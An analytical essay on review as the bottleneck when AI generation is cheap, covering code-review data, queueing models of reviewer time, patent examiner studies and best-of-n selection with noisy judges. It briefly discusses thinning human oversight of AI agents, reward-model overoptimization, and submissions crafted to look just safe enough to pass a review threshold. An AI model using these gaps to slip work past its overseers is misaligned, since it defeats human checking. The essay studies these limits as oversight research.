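# Human Judgment as the Bottleneck When Generation Becomes Cheap

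## What it means for review to be the bottleneck

Review is the step at which someone decides whether a piece of work is good enough to use. An editor reviews a submitted paper, a programmer reviews a colleague's change to shared code, and a moderator reviews a post that a user has reported. When work was slow to produce, reviewers could usually keep up. AI systems now produce code, papers, posts and answers in minutes, and people read no faster than before. Review is the bottleneck when it is the slowest stage. Producing more then adds to the reviewers' backlog and only slightly increases the output of good work.

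*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one firm as this happened. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally read before it is merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

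It is harder to tell whether the code got worse. Merge and revert rates stayed roughly the same, but He and colleagues caution that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient. Reverts reflect only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

Review used to keep pace with new code by luck, according to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), because junior programmers wrote slowly enough that their experienced colleagues had time to read everything. Complaints that review no longer keeps up are common, but it is uncertain how widespread the problem is. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

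The bottleneck can also move to another stage. In June, the head of the team behind Anthropic's coding tool listed verification, code review and security as the new constraints (Anthropic, *Running an AI-native engineering org*, 2026). By October, Anthropic (2026) instead named its source control and build systems, after merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September. People can hardly be reading 30,000 changes a day line by line. In June, the team was already leaving style, routine bugs and tests to the AI and keeping human reviewers for matters such as security and legal risk.

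### Candidates, judges and their errors

A candidate is an output that may be accepted or rejected, such as a patch, post, paper or answer. The judge scores or accepts candidates, and may be a person, a test suite or another AI model. Review capacity is the time reviewers have in a given period to review at the depth the task requires, so an hour of skimming doesn't count if the task needs close reading.

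Judges make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of bad candidates that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good candidates that the judge rejects. The base rate is the share of candidates that are good before anyone looks at them. Precision, the share of accepted candidates that really are good, depends on all three. With base rate b, false positive rate FP and false negative rate FN:

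precision = b(1 − FN) / [b(1 − FN) + (1 − b)FP]

Suppose a reviewer rejects 10% of good patches and accepts 20% of bad ones. If 700 of 1,000 patches are good, the reviewer accepts 630 good and 60 bad, so precision (the share of accepted patches that are good) is 91%. If only 300 are good, the reviewer accepts 270 good and 140 bad, and precision drops to 66% even though the reviewer's error rates haven't changed.

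Cheap generation may well lower the base rate in this way, because the cost of making things used to filter some of them out. Harjot Gill, who runs the company that sponsored the survey, told Kerner that product managers once weeded out ideas before anyone wrote code because engineering time was expensive. Now, he said, "review is the only gate left". Gill has a commercial interest in this claim, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

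Content moderators look for bad items, so in their work a "positive" is a bad item instead of a good one. The base rate is the share of posts that break the rules, the false positive rate is the share of harmless posts flagged, the false negative rate is the share of violating posts missed, and precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules.

### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on review as an inequality. If V candidates arrive in a period, each needs L hours of reviewer time at the required depth, and reviewers have C hours available, then proper review of everything is possible only if

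V × L ≤ C

A team that receives 60 changes a day, each needing half an hour of review, needs 30 hours of review a day. Ten reviewers with two hours each can supply 20. The ratio C/(V × L), which Naito calls coverage, is then 20/30, or two thirds.

Counting candidates alone can mislead, because L varies widely. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification to one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, V grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. If each reviewer had spent the same hours reviewing and each change had needed the same time, coverage would have fallen to about half its earlier level. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which would lower coverage further, while longer reviewing hours would raise it.

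When the condition fails, one possibility is that candidates wait. Waiting preserves the standard of review, but the delay can be long. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) considers the staff at Anthropic who read records of what its internal AI agents have done, at a rate of about 50 a week. At that pace, they would need nearly two years to review an incident that raised 5,000 alarms, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

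Candidates can also go through with no human review at all, as about a third of pull requests did at He's firm by the end. Or everything gets a review and each review becomes shallower. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large multinational software company. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said this happened more than before AI-assisted coding, against 19% who said less. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". (A later section uses a queueing model to work out how fast the time per item shrinks.)

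The remaining option is to hand the checking to a machine. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records a week. AI filters and summarises these, and people read 50, or about one in 2,000.

The queue is the only one of these outcomes that is easy to see. Suppose 1,000 candidates arrive, 5% contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. They catch 40 and miss 10. If volume doubles at the same error rate and hurried reviewers catch only 40%, they still catch 40 errors but miss 60. Missed errors have risen sixfold, but a manager who counts only the caught ones sees no change. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors increase with volume.

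Adding reviewers helps only for a limited time if the load keeps compounding. Naito calculates that when V × L grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. It is best used to identify which quantities matter, and someone still has to measure L and C in each field.

### Why some checks cost more than others

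L depends heavily on what the reviewer is trying to establish. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) sorts questions by whether their answers are easy or hard to verify. It is easy to verify that a sudoku solution is valid, that code passes a specific test, or that a formalized proof is sound. It is hard to verify that code fulfils its specification, that a proof written for human readers is sound, or that an academic paper is of high quality.

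The items in these lists come in near-pairs, such as tests and specifications. A test runs the code on particular inputs and compares the result with an expected answer, which a computer does in moments. A specification covers everything the program ought to do, including cases nobody thought to test. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team found out after the change had gone in. Proofs differ in a similar way. A program such as Lean can check each step of a formalized argument, so people only have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they care about. When a proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, a reader has to fill in the steps.

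Designs, medical claims and research ideas have no such checker. A treatment's effect on patients takes months or years to show, so a reviewer who has to decide today can only estimate it.

Cunningham also counts some matters of taste as easy to check, such as whether a joke is funny or an image looks good. The viewer's reaction is the standard in these cases, and getting it takes a second or two. Judging 100,000 images at two seconds each would still take about 56 hours.

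How much a larger supply of candidates is worth also depends on how hard they are to check. Cunningham sketches this with a standard search problem in which someone has n ideas of unknown value, can learn the value of any one by giving up c in value, and stops on finding one that is good enough. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If c is 0.02, the best strategy yields 0.48 on average with one idea and 0.79 with ten, so the nine extra ideas add 0.31. If c is 0.32, it yields 0.18 with one idea and 0.20 with ten, so the extra ideas add only 0.02. The sketch also optimistically assumes that each check reveals the true value. Real judges make mistakes, which matters a good deal when people generate many candidates and keep the one that scores highest.

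### The economic argument and its premise

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the point to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating tasks is falling faster than the cost of verifying the results, so that growth comes to depend on how much work people can verify. The paper is a theoretical model, and its core is a pair of cost formulas, which in simplified form are:

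cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

Feedback delay is the time until an outcome is known, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even if the expert spends little of it working, because whoever approved the work stays liable until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost by letting an expert anticipate the outcome, but experts' fees also rise with experience, and can rise faster than their speed.

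A firm automates a task when a machine does it for less than a worker's wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than it is worth to the firm. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what has been called the Runaway Risk Zone. Firms have a motive to automate these tasks anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the damage.

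Much of the conclusion follows from how Catalini and colleagues model costs. Computing power affects the cost of automating but not the cost of verifying, so the gap between them must widen as computing power grows, unless something shortens the feedback delay or adds to human experience. Their definitions also support the conclusion, because once a machine can perform a check, such as running a unit test, they reclassify it as execution and count only the part that needs a person as verification.

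The premise is that verification stays limited by human time. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". That is a fair description of reading speed, but a much less secure claim about how many human hours a given check requires, which people dispute. Cunningham, writing before the paper appeared, expected language models to reduce the work of verification across knowledge work and thought they might turn out to be better at refereeing than at writing. Osmani already has AI agents sort incoming pull requests and finds that this has changed how the reviewing day goes.

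Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools for observing AI systems could make checking cheaper, but they distrust AI verifying AI because, as Murray explains in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, two systems that share the same assumptions can reinforce the same errors. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a machine judge fails on different candidates from the ones the generator gets wrong, which can be tested. The survey evidence so far doesn't strongly support either side. Newman and colleagues found that most developers thought AI had made their reviewing faster and better, yet those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up. They may have turned to the tools because their workloads were already heavy. The premise that review is the bottleneck seems strongest where it takes a long time to find out whether something is true, as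 with a medical claim, and weakest where someone can build a mechanical check.

### Human ratings in AI training

Developers run into the same shortage when they train AI models. People rate a model's outputs, often by reading two answers to one question and choosing the better. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers and tends to give higher scores to the ones people preferred. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards answers that score well. The review capacity behind these scores is the raters' time. A training run can generate millions of answers, far more than the raters could read, so nearly all the scores are guesses based on ratings of other answers. The harder the training pushes towards high scores, the more the errors in those guesses matter. Developers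 can avoid the problem where a test suite or a proof checker can settle whether an answer is right. For other tasks they need ratings from people or from another model, and Pistillo and colleagues list supplying the reward signal among the jobs that the leading AI companies have largely handed to AI.

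## How overload reduces the time spent on each item

If a team has to review everything and can't add hours, twice as many candidates means half as much time for each. Most teams can also let some work wait, or leave some unchecked and repair the mistakes later. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to model how these choices affect one another when people review AI-written drafts. The model predicts that AI assistance can lengthen the queue even when it saves time on the average task, and that reviewers have good reason to check less as they get busier.

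### The model

Tasks, such as customer complaints, legal files or code changes, arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. People do the whole job on the manual route. On the AI-assisted route, the AI writes a draft, which takes almost no human time, and a reviewer spends r hours checking it.

The longer the check, the smaller the chance that an error escapes. The model writes this chance as p(r):

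p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer looks, and κ (kappa) is the reviewer's skill. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because the reviewer catches the easiest errors in the first few minutes. In the previous section's terms, p(r) is the share of drafts that are bad multiplied by the reviewer's false positive rate. If 20% of drafts are bad and the reviewer accepts a quarter of those, p(r) is 5%.

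An escaped error comes back to the same team as rework, which takes R hours. An AI-assisted task therefore takes r hours of human time if all goes well and r + R hours if an error escapes. Two averages summarise the workload. One is m, the mean number of hours per task, which on the AI-assisted route is r + p(r) × (mean of R). The other is q, the mean of the squared hours, which depends heavily on the longest tasks. If the team supplies C hours of attention per hour on the clock, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is

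W = λq / (2C(C − λm))

Queueing theorists have used this formula since the 1930s. It holds only under the capacity condition, that the incoming work, λm, is less than C. As λm approaches C, the wait grows without limit.

The square matters because a longer task is both more likely to be in progress when a new item arrives and slower to finish. A new item is ten times as likely to arrive during a ten-hour task as during a one-hour task, and it then waits ten times as long for that task to finish, so the ten-hour task adds a hundred times as much waiting.

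### Why a faster average can mean a longer wait

Suppose C is 1, as with a single reviewer who works without a break. Manual tasks take one hour on average and don't vary much, so q is 1.25. AI-assisted tasks need 0.2 hours of review, and 5% of them come back for ten hours of rework. The mean is 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.7 hours, so AI saves 30% of the human time. But the 5% that go wrong take 10.2 hours each, and squaring those times raises q to 5.24.

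| Tasks per hour | Spare capacity, manual | Spare capacity, AI-assisted | Wait, manual (hours) | Wait, AI-assisted (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.335 | 11.9 | 7.4 |

AI assistance more than triples the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour but cuts it by more than a third at 0.95. The effect reverses because the formula divides q by the team's spare capacity, C − λm, and AI raises both. It multiplies q by 4.2 at every arrival rate, but the gain in spare capacity depends on how busy the team already was. At 0.5 tasks an hour, spare capacity grows by a factor of only 1.3, from 0.50 to 0.65. At 0.95, it grows by a factor of 6.7, from 0.05 to 0.335, which more than offsets the larger q. The wait is the same with or without AI at about 0.91 tasks an hour.

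The balance point depends on the inputs. In their own example, Bartolucci and Vivo assume that review takes half an hour and 15% of drafts come back, which gives a mean of 0.85 hours per task. AI then shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. In both examples, a manager who tracked only the average time per task would see an improvement at every arrival rate, even those where the queue gets longer.

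In this model, as long as the tasks are all alike and the queue is stable, each extra task sent to AI moves the wait in the same direction, so the wait is shortest when AI does all of the tasks or none of them. In practice tasks differ, and a team could keep for itself the ones that AI handles badly.

### Why busy reviewers check less

So far we have assumed that every draft gets the same r hours of review. In practice, a reviewer glances at a draft and then decides how closely to read it. A routine request looks safer than a draft with vague citations or missing calculations. Let π be the reviewer's estimate, after that glance, of the probability that the draft contains an error, and let K be the loss if the error escapes review. Let θ (theta) be the loss from spending an hour of reviewer time on one draft, which delays everything behind it in the queue by an hour.

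It pays to keep reading for as long as the next minute prevents more loss than it causes in delay. Each minute removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left, so reading becomes less worthwhile as the risk falls. If enough review could catch every error, the reviewer should stop when the remaining risk reaches

π* = θ / (κK)

If a draft's risk looks lower than π* at first glance, the reviewer should pass it without checking it. As reviewer time grows scarcer, θ rises and π* rises with it. More drafts then pass unchecked, and the reviewer spends less time checking each of the rest.

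Suppose κ is 2, so that an hour of review removes about 86% of the risk, and an undetected error is as bad as losing ten hours of reviewer time on a quiet day (θ = 1, K = 10). The threshold is then 5%. A draft with a 30% risk gets 54 minutes of review, and one with a 10% risk gets 21. If θ rises to 4, the threshold becomes 20%, so the riskier draft gets 12 minutes and the other gets none.

Each doubling of θ shortens every check by the same amount, 21 minutes in this example, so the shortest checks disappear first. θ can rise quickly because it grows with the inverse square of the team's spare capacity. If spare capacity falls from 20% to 10%, θ rises at least fourfold, before allowing for the time that shorter checks free up. That freed time makes the exact outcome harder to predict. Bartolucci and Vivo find that the equations can have more than one solution, and that θ plausibly, but not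 necessarily, rises with load.

They also compare two workloads that arrive at the same rate, one with more risky drafts. The threshold settles at about 11% for the ordinary workload and 33% for the riskier one. The team with the riskier workload ends up with the laxer rule because risky drafts take more time and lengthen the queue. Many workplaces are busiest when their cases are hardest, for instance at the end of a financial quarter.

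Overload can reduce the time spent on each item even when reviewers are alert and careful, and fatigue would add to the effect. The effect would fit the falling share of human-reviewed pull requests at the firm that He and colleagues studied, although a change in company policy could have caused the same decline.

The result depends on K staying fixed while the queue grows. But K can include the time it takes to correct an error, and when reviewers are scarce, an hour of correction becomes more valuable, just as an hour of checking does. If escaped errors only take up the same team's time, θ cancels out of the formula and the threshold shouldn't move. Cutting checks could even lengthen the queue. In the worked example, suppose that reviewing for 0.4 hours instead of 0.2 would lower the share of tasks that come back from 5% to 2%. The mean would fall to 0.6 hours and q to 2.32, and the wait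 at 0.95 tasks an hour would drop from 7.4 hours to 2.6. The incentive to check less is therefore strongest when the mistakes affect customers or another department instead of the reviewing team.

### When AI rescues an overloaded team

AI assistance can stop an overloaded team's backlog from growing if three conditions hold:

- An AI-assisted task takes less human time than a manual one, counting both review and expected rework: r + p(r) × (mean of R) must be less than the manual mean.
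- The team could keep up if it used AI for every task.
- The team sends enough of its tasks to AI. The minimum share is (λ × manual mean − C) / (λ × (manual mean − AI-assisted mean)).

With the numbers above and 1.2 tasks arriving an hour, the manual team would need 1.2 hours of attention for every hour it has. Full AI assistance would reduce this to 0.84 hours. To keep up, the team would have to send at least 56% of tasks to AI. Beyond about 1.43 tasks an hour, even full AI assistance would not be enough. Waits can also be long when the queue has stopped growing. At 1.2 tasks an hour with full AI assistance, the average wait would be nearly 20 hours.

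The first condition requires much more than fast drafting. If 8% of tasks came back instead of 5%, an AI-assisted task would take 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 hour of human time, the same as a manual one, so AI would provide no relief even though drafts still took seconds.

Organisations can also easily misjudge whether the first condition holds. If another department handled the rework in the example, the first team would record 0.2 hours per task and, at 0.5 tasks an hour, a wait of about 40 seconds. The organisation would still spend another half an hour per task on repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend that organisations follow tasks after handoff and record whether they come back. A short trial may not be enough, because rare, time-consuming failures largely determine q and the trial may miss them.

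### What the model leaves out

The model predicts how AI-assisted teams will behave without measuring any real team, and the numbers in its examples are illustrative. It also treats the reviewers as one pool of attention that handles one task at a time. In real organisations, AI may save junior staff time while adding work for the few senior people who can judge difficult cases. A team could also keep reviewing while one member spends ten hours on a repair, so its waits would probably grow less than those in the table.

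Reviewing skill, κ, is also fixed in the model. It doesn't improve with practice or decline when a reviewer stops doing the work by hand. The quality of the AI's drafts and the arrival rate are constant too, although people who face a long wait may give up or submit the same request twice. The model also assumes that no one tries to get bad work through on purpose, but an attacker who learned the threshold could make submissions look just safe enough to escape a check.

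### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The model assumes that shorter reviews let more errors through. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested this assumption using US Patent Office data from before generative AI. Patent examiners search earlier patents and publications (the "prior art") and decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. They spend about 19 hours on the average application.

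The patent office sets the expected hours by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14, about half the time for the same job. Time pressure should lead to more grants rather than to random mistakes, because the law presumes that an application deserves a patent, and an examiner who can't find and write down a reason to refuse has to grant one.

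Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, and matched them to staff records for about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors hand out applications more or less at random within each technical group, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better applications. The researchers checked whether promoted examiners received more applications from large companies, and found almost no change from GS-11 upwards.

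The table shows how outcomes differed between GS-7 and GS-14, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Average in the data | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 | Change after adding controls for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Obviousness as a share of the types of rejection used | 45.4% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 54.6% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
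| US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44.2% | not given | −7.0 |

Examiners granted more patents and searched less. They also cut back on rejecting inventions as obvious, one of their most time-consuming tasks. An examiner can reject an invention as not new with a single earlier document that already covers it, but to reject it as obvious, the examiner usually has to piece several documents together and argue that a skilled person would have combined them.

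### Separating time from experience

Promoted examiners have also been in the job longer, and experience alone might change how readily they grant. The researchers compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, which removes differences between lenient and strict examiners, and adjusted for office-wide changes from year to year. They then added controls for experience in two-year bands. (Exact years wouldn't work, because each calendar year adds exactly one year to everybody's experience, so the two effects can't be separated.) These controls cut the rise in the grant rate from 18.6 points to 10.3, which is the safer figure to rely on.

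The timing within each grade is more persuasive. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while examiners stayed at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than five points lower than when they reached that grade. Obviousness rejections dropped at promotions and recovered in between. If experience made people lenient, grant rates should have kept climbing between promotions. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, until the next promotion leaves them less time to do so. If so, reviewing skill grows with practice, whereas the queueing model treats κ as fixed.

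This evidence is weaker for the lower grades, because only 16% of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, and those who do may be unusual. Examiners might also grant more patents because they are taking advantage of less oversight. They can sign off some decisions alone after their last promotion within GS-13, and all decisions at GS-14. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in oversight, and an examiner who was slacking would have little reason to cut back on obviousness rejections in particular. The data still can't rule out that supervisors relaxed their oversight informally.

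### Whether the extra patents were bad

A higher grant rate shows that examiners became more lenient. To conclude that they made more mistakes, the researchers have to assume that examiners with enough time get the decision right on average. If junior examiners reject too many good applications, some of the additional grants would be correct decisions.

The European and Japanese patent offices apply broadly similar standards to the US office and spend more on each application, so their decisions are a useful check on US grants. Among inventions whose owners sought protection in all three places, the patents that US examiners granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to be granted by both foreign offices than those granted at GS-7. Since average quality by this measure fell as the number of grants grew, the additional patents were probably below average. That doesn't prove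 they were invalid. The foreign offices make mistakes too, and inventors who apply in all three places may not be typical.

An earlier draft by Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used other measures of quality, with mixed results. Owners were about 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if an examiner had granted it at GS-14 rather than GS-7, but later patents cited both groups about equally often. Renewals and citations reflect a patent's value more than whether it met the legal standard, so the foreign decisions are the better test.

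The study gives good evidence that cutting review time lets more weak work through when reviewers must explain rejections but not acceptances. It doesn't test the rule about thresholds, because the patent office imposed the cuts through a quota, whereas reviewers in the queueing model choose which drafts to check. In a field where reviewers reject by default, the same pressure might lead them to turn down more good work instead.

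### Whether lighter review can be sensible

Less careful review can be reasonable. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the Patent Office was "rationally ignorant". Few patents matter economically, so it could make sense to leave close scrutiny to the courts in the rare cases that reach them. In the queueing model's terms, K is small for most applications, so the threshold for checking should be high.

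*Comments on Examination Time Goals* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) estimates that the patent office would issue 40,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at grade GS-7. But on a fixed budget, the office would process fewer applications and its backlog would grow. Frakes and Wasserman suspect that the office puts too much weight on speed because a backlog is much easier to measure than the quality of a decision. They urged it to vary examination time in controlled experiments, which would separate the effect of time from that of promotion. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Wasserman and Frakes, 2019) answered Lemley directly. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, it found that some of Lemley's rough guesses about the costs were wrong and that giving examiners more time would probably pay for itself.

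## Picking the best of many with an imperfect judge

The sections so far treated each candidate as a separate job to review, but when generation is easy, people can also produce many candidates for one job and keep the best. In this method, called best-of-n, a generator makes n candidates, a judge scores them, and the highest scorer wins. Extra candidates could only help if the judge were perfect, but an imperfect judge picks whatever looks best, and a larger pool contains more bad candidates that look good. Depending on the judge's mistakes, a larger n can keep raising quality, stop helping, or make the result worse.

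### Judges that pass or fail candidates

The simplest judge gives one of two verdicts, as a test suite does, and the first candidate to pass wins. The chance that the winner is good is then the judge's precision, which the first section gave as

b(1 − FN) / [b(1 − FN) + (1 − b)FP]

where b is the base rate, and FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates. The number of candidates, n, doesn't appear in the formula. Generating more candidates makes it likelier that something passes, but a candidate that passes is no likelier to be good.

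Suppose 5% of candidates are good, and the judge is wrong about 10% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Best-of-10 raises the chance of picking a good candidate from 5% to 25%, and best-of-30 raises it to 32%, but best-of-1,000 is still at 32%. If only 1% of candidates are good, that chance never exceeds about 8%.

Odds show more easily how each error rate affects the ceiling. A pass from the judge multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by (1 − FN)/FP, which is 9 in this example. Odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. Halving the false positive rate to 5% would raise the ceiling to 49%, whereas eliminating false negatives would raise it only to 34%. For a ceiling of 90%, the judge could accept only about one in 190 bad candidates.

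False negatives alone do much less harm. If a judge never accepts a bad candidate but rejects 10% of good ones, 66 candidates give a 95% chance of finding a good one. If the judge rejects half of the good ones, the same chance requires 119 candidates. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove this asymmetry for best-of-n, treating each error separately. When a judge makes both errors, false negatives also lower the ceiling. In the example above, rejecting half of the good candidates would cut it from 32% to 21%.

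Agrawal and colleagues also list error rates for several process reward models, which judge mathematical reasoning by scoring each step of a solution instead of only its answer. The last column, calculated from the error rates, is the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a step is correct.

| Judge | Good steps rejected | Bad steps accepted | Overall benchmark score | Effect of a pass on the odds |
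|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 5% | 69% | 65.5 | × 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 17% | 49% | 64.3 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 42% | 66.8 | × 2.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 48% | 26% | 50.5 | × 2.0 |

GenPRM has the lowest overall score, yet a pass from it is as informative as one from GPT-4o and more informative than one from Qwen-PRM. An average over both kinds of error is therefore a poor guide to choosing a judge for best-of-n. Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency partly to training data. In one widely used set, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the solutions are, so a judge that tends to approve steps looks accurate. They retrained a judge on pairs of right and wrong next steps, which cut the share of bad steps it accepted from 69% to 47%.

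### When more attempts at code stop paying

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in code. They had language models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and used the benchmark's own unit tests as the judge. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed whether the solutions that passed were correct. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried.

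The researchers also included a penalty for accepting bad code. If a correct solution is worth 1 and a faulty one loses C, accepting solutions is worthwhile only when precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is above C/(1 + C). With C = 4, that threshold is 80%, and the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though extra attempts carried no penalty.

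The number of attempts, n, affects precision even though it isn't in the precision formula, because base rates differ between problems. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with 80% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The tests pass every correct solution and 10% of faulty ones. After one attempt per problem, 87% of the accepted solutions are correct. If each problem instead gets up to 20 attempts, stopping at the first pass, only 56% are correct. Easy problems usually pass early, so most of the solutions accepted later are faulty solutions to hard problems.

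The optimum was much higher than five for some models when errors did little harm, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also used human-written tests that rejected no correct solutions, and few software teams have such tests. A stronger generator raises the limit on performance because more of its candidates are good, so today's models would do better on these problems than models from 2024.

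### Scores with random error

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict. Suppose each candidate's true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's score is that quality plus independent normal noise with the same mean and standard deviation. A high score can come from high quality or lucky noise. Because the two vary equally, each accounts for half of the score on average, so a winner with a score of 4 has an expected true quality of 2.

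Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and noise both average zero,

expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

The table shows what this means for the winner. The last column assumes that review time is limited, as discussed below.

| Candidates | True quality, perfect judge | Winner's score, noisy judge | Winner's true quality, noisy judge | Winner's true quality, fixed review time |
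|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.32 |

With this kind of error, more candidates always help on average. But as the list grows, the winning score also overestimates the winner's quality by more, rising from 1.09 to 2.29. A user who knows how noisy the judge is can correct the score by halving it, which gives a realistic expectation but doesn't change which candidate wins. Searching 1,000 candidates with the noisy judge gives about the same result as searching 56 with a perfect one.

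These figures assume that the judge is equally accurate however many candidates there are. But a reviewer with a fixed number of hours has less time for each candidate as the number grows. If the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the time spent on each candidate, and the reviewer has time to review ten at the original accuracy, the winner's quality peaks at about 1.10 with 13 candidates. It falls to 0.76 with 100 and 0.32 with 1,000. Under these assumptions, a reviewer who divides the time equally among 1,000 candidates does worse than one who spends it all on ten chosen at random.

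The distribution of the judge's errors also matters. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where true quality has an upper limit and the judge's errors are independent of that quality. If the errors are normal, adding candidates keeps helping. If they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, the benefit levels off. If they have heavy tails, so that very large errors are more common still, the winner's expected quality eventually returns to that of a candidate picked at random.

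An extreme score can come from high quality, judge error, or both. If the judge's errors are normally distributed, an error of 6 is far less likely than an error of 5, so some of the score probably reflects quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the two are almost equally likely, and an extreme score mostly indicates that the judge made a huge mistake.

### When bad candidates vary more than good ones

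The judge's errors may also depend on the quality of the answer. Good answers to a mathematics problem tend to resemble one another, while wrong ones can differ in many ways, and a few may have features that the judge overvalues. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) therefore gives good and bad candidates separate score distributions. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring good candidate outscores the highest-scoring bad one.

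Suppose half the candidates are good. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while bad candidates' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance that the winner is good then changes with n as follows.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

Best-of-n picks the candidate with the highest score, even when a lower score is better evidence of quality. With a few candidates, good ones usually win because their average score is higher. With many, the winning score is extremely high, and bad candidates are more likely to reach such scores because theirs vary more. In this example, a score of about 1.8 is the best sign of quality, since good candidates get it 2.2 times as often as bad ones. Above 3.5, a candidate is more likely to be bad than good, and at 5 it is nearly eight times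 as likely to be bad.

Yano and colleagues estimate where the trouble starts. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting the two groups' highest scores equal gives

n* = exp[(gap in means)² / (2 × (gap in spreads)²)]

For a mean gap of 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, as here, and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Halving the difference in standard deviations raises n* to the fourth power, so a small error in measuring that difference can change n* greatly.

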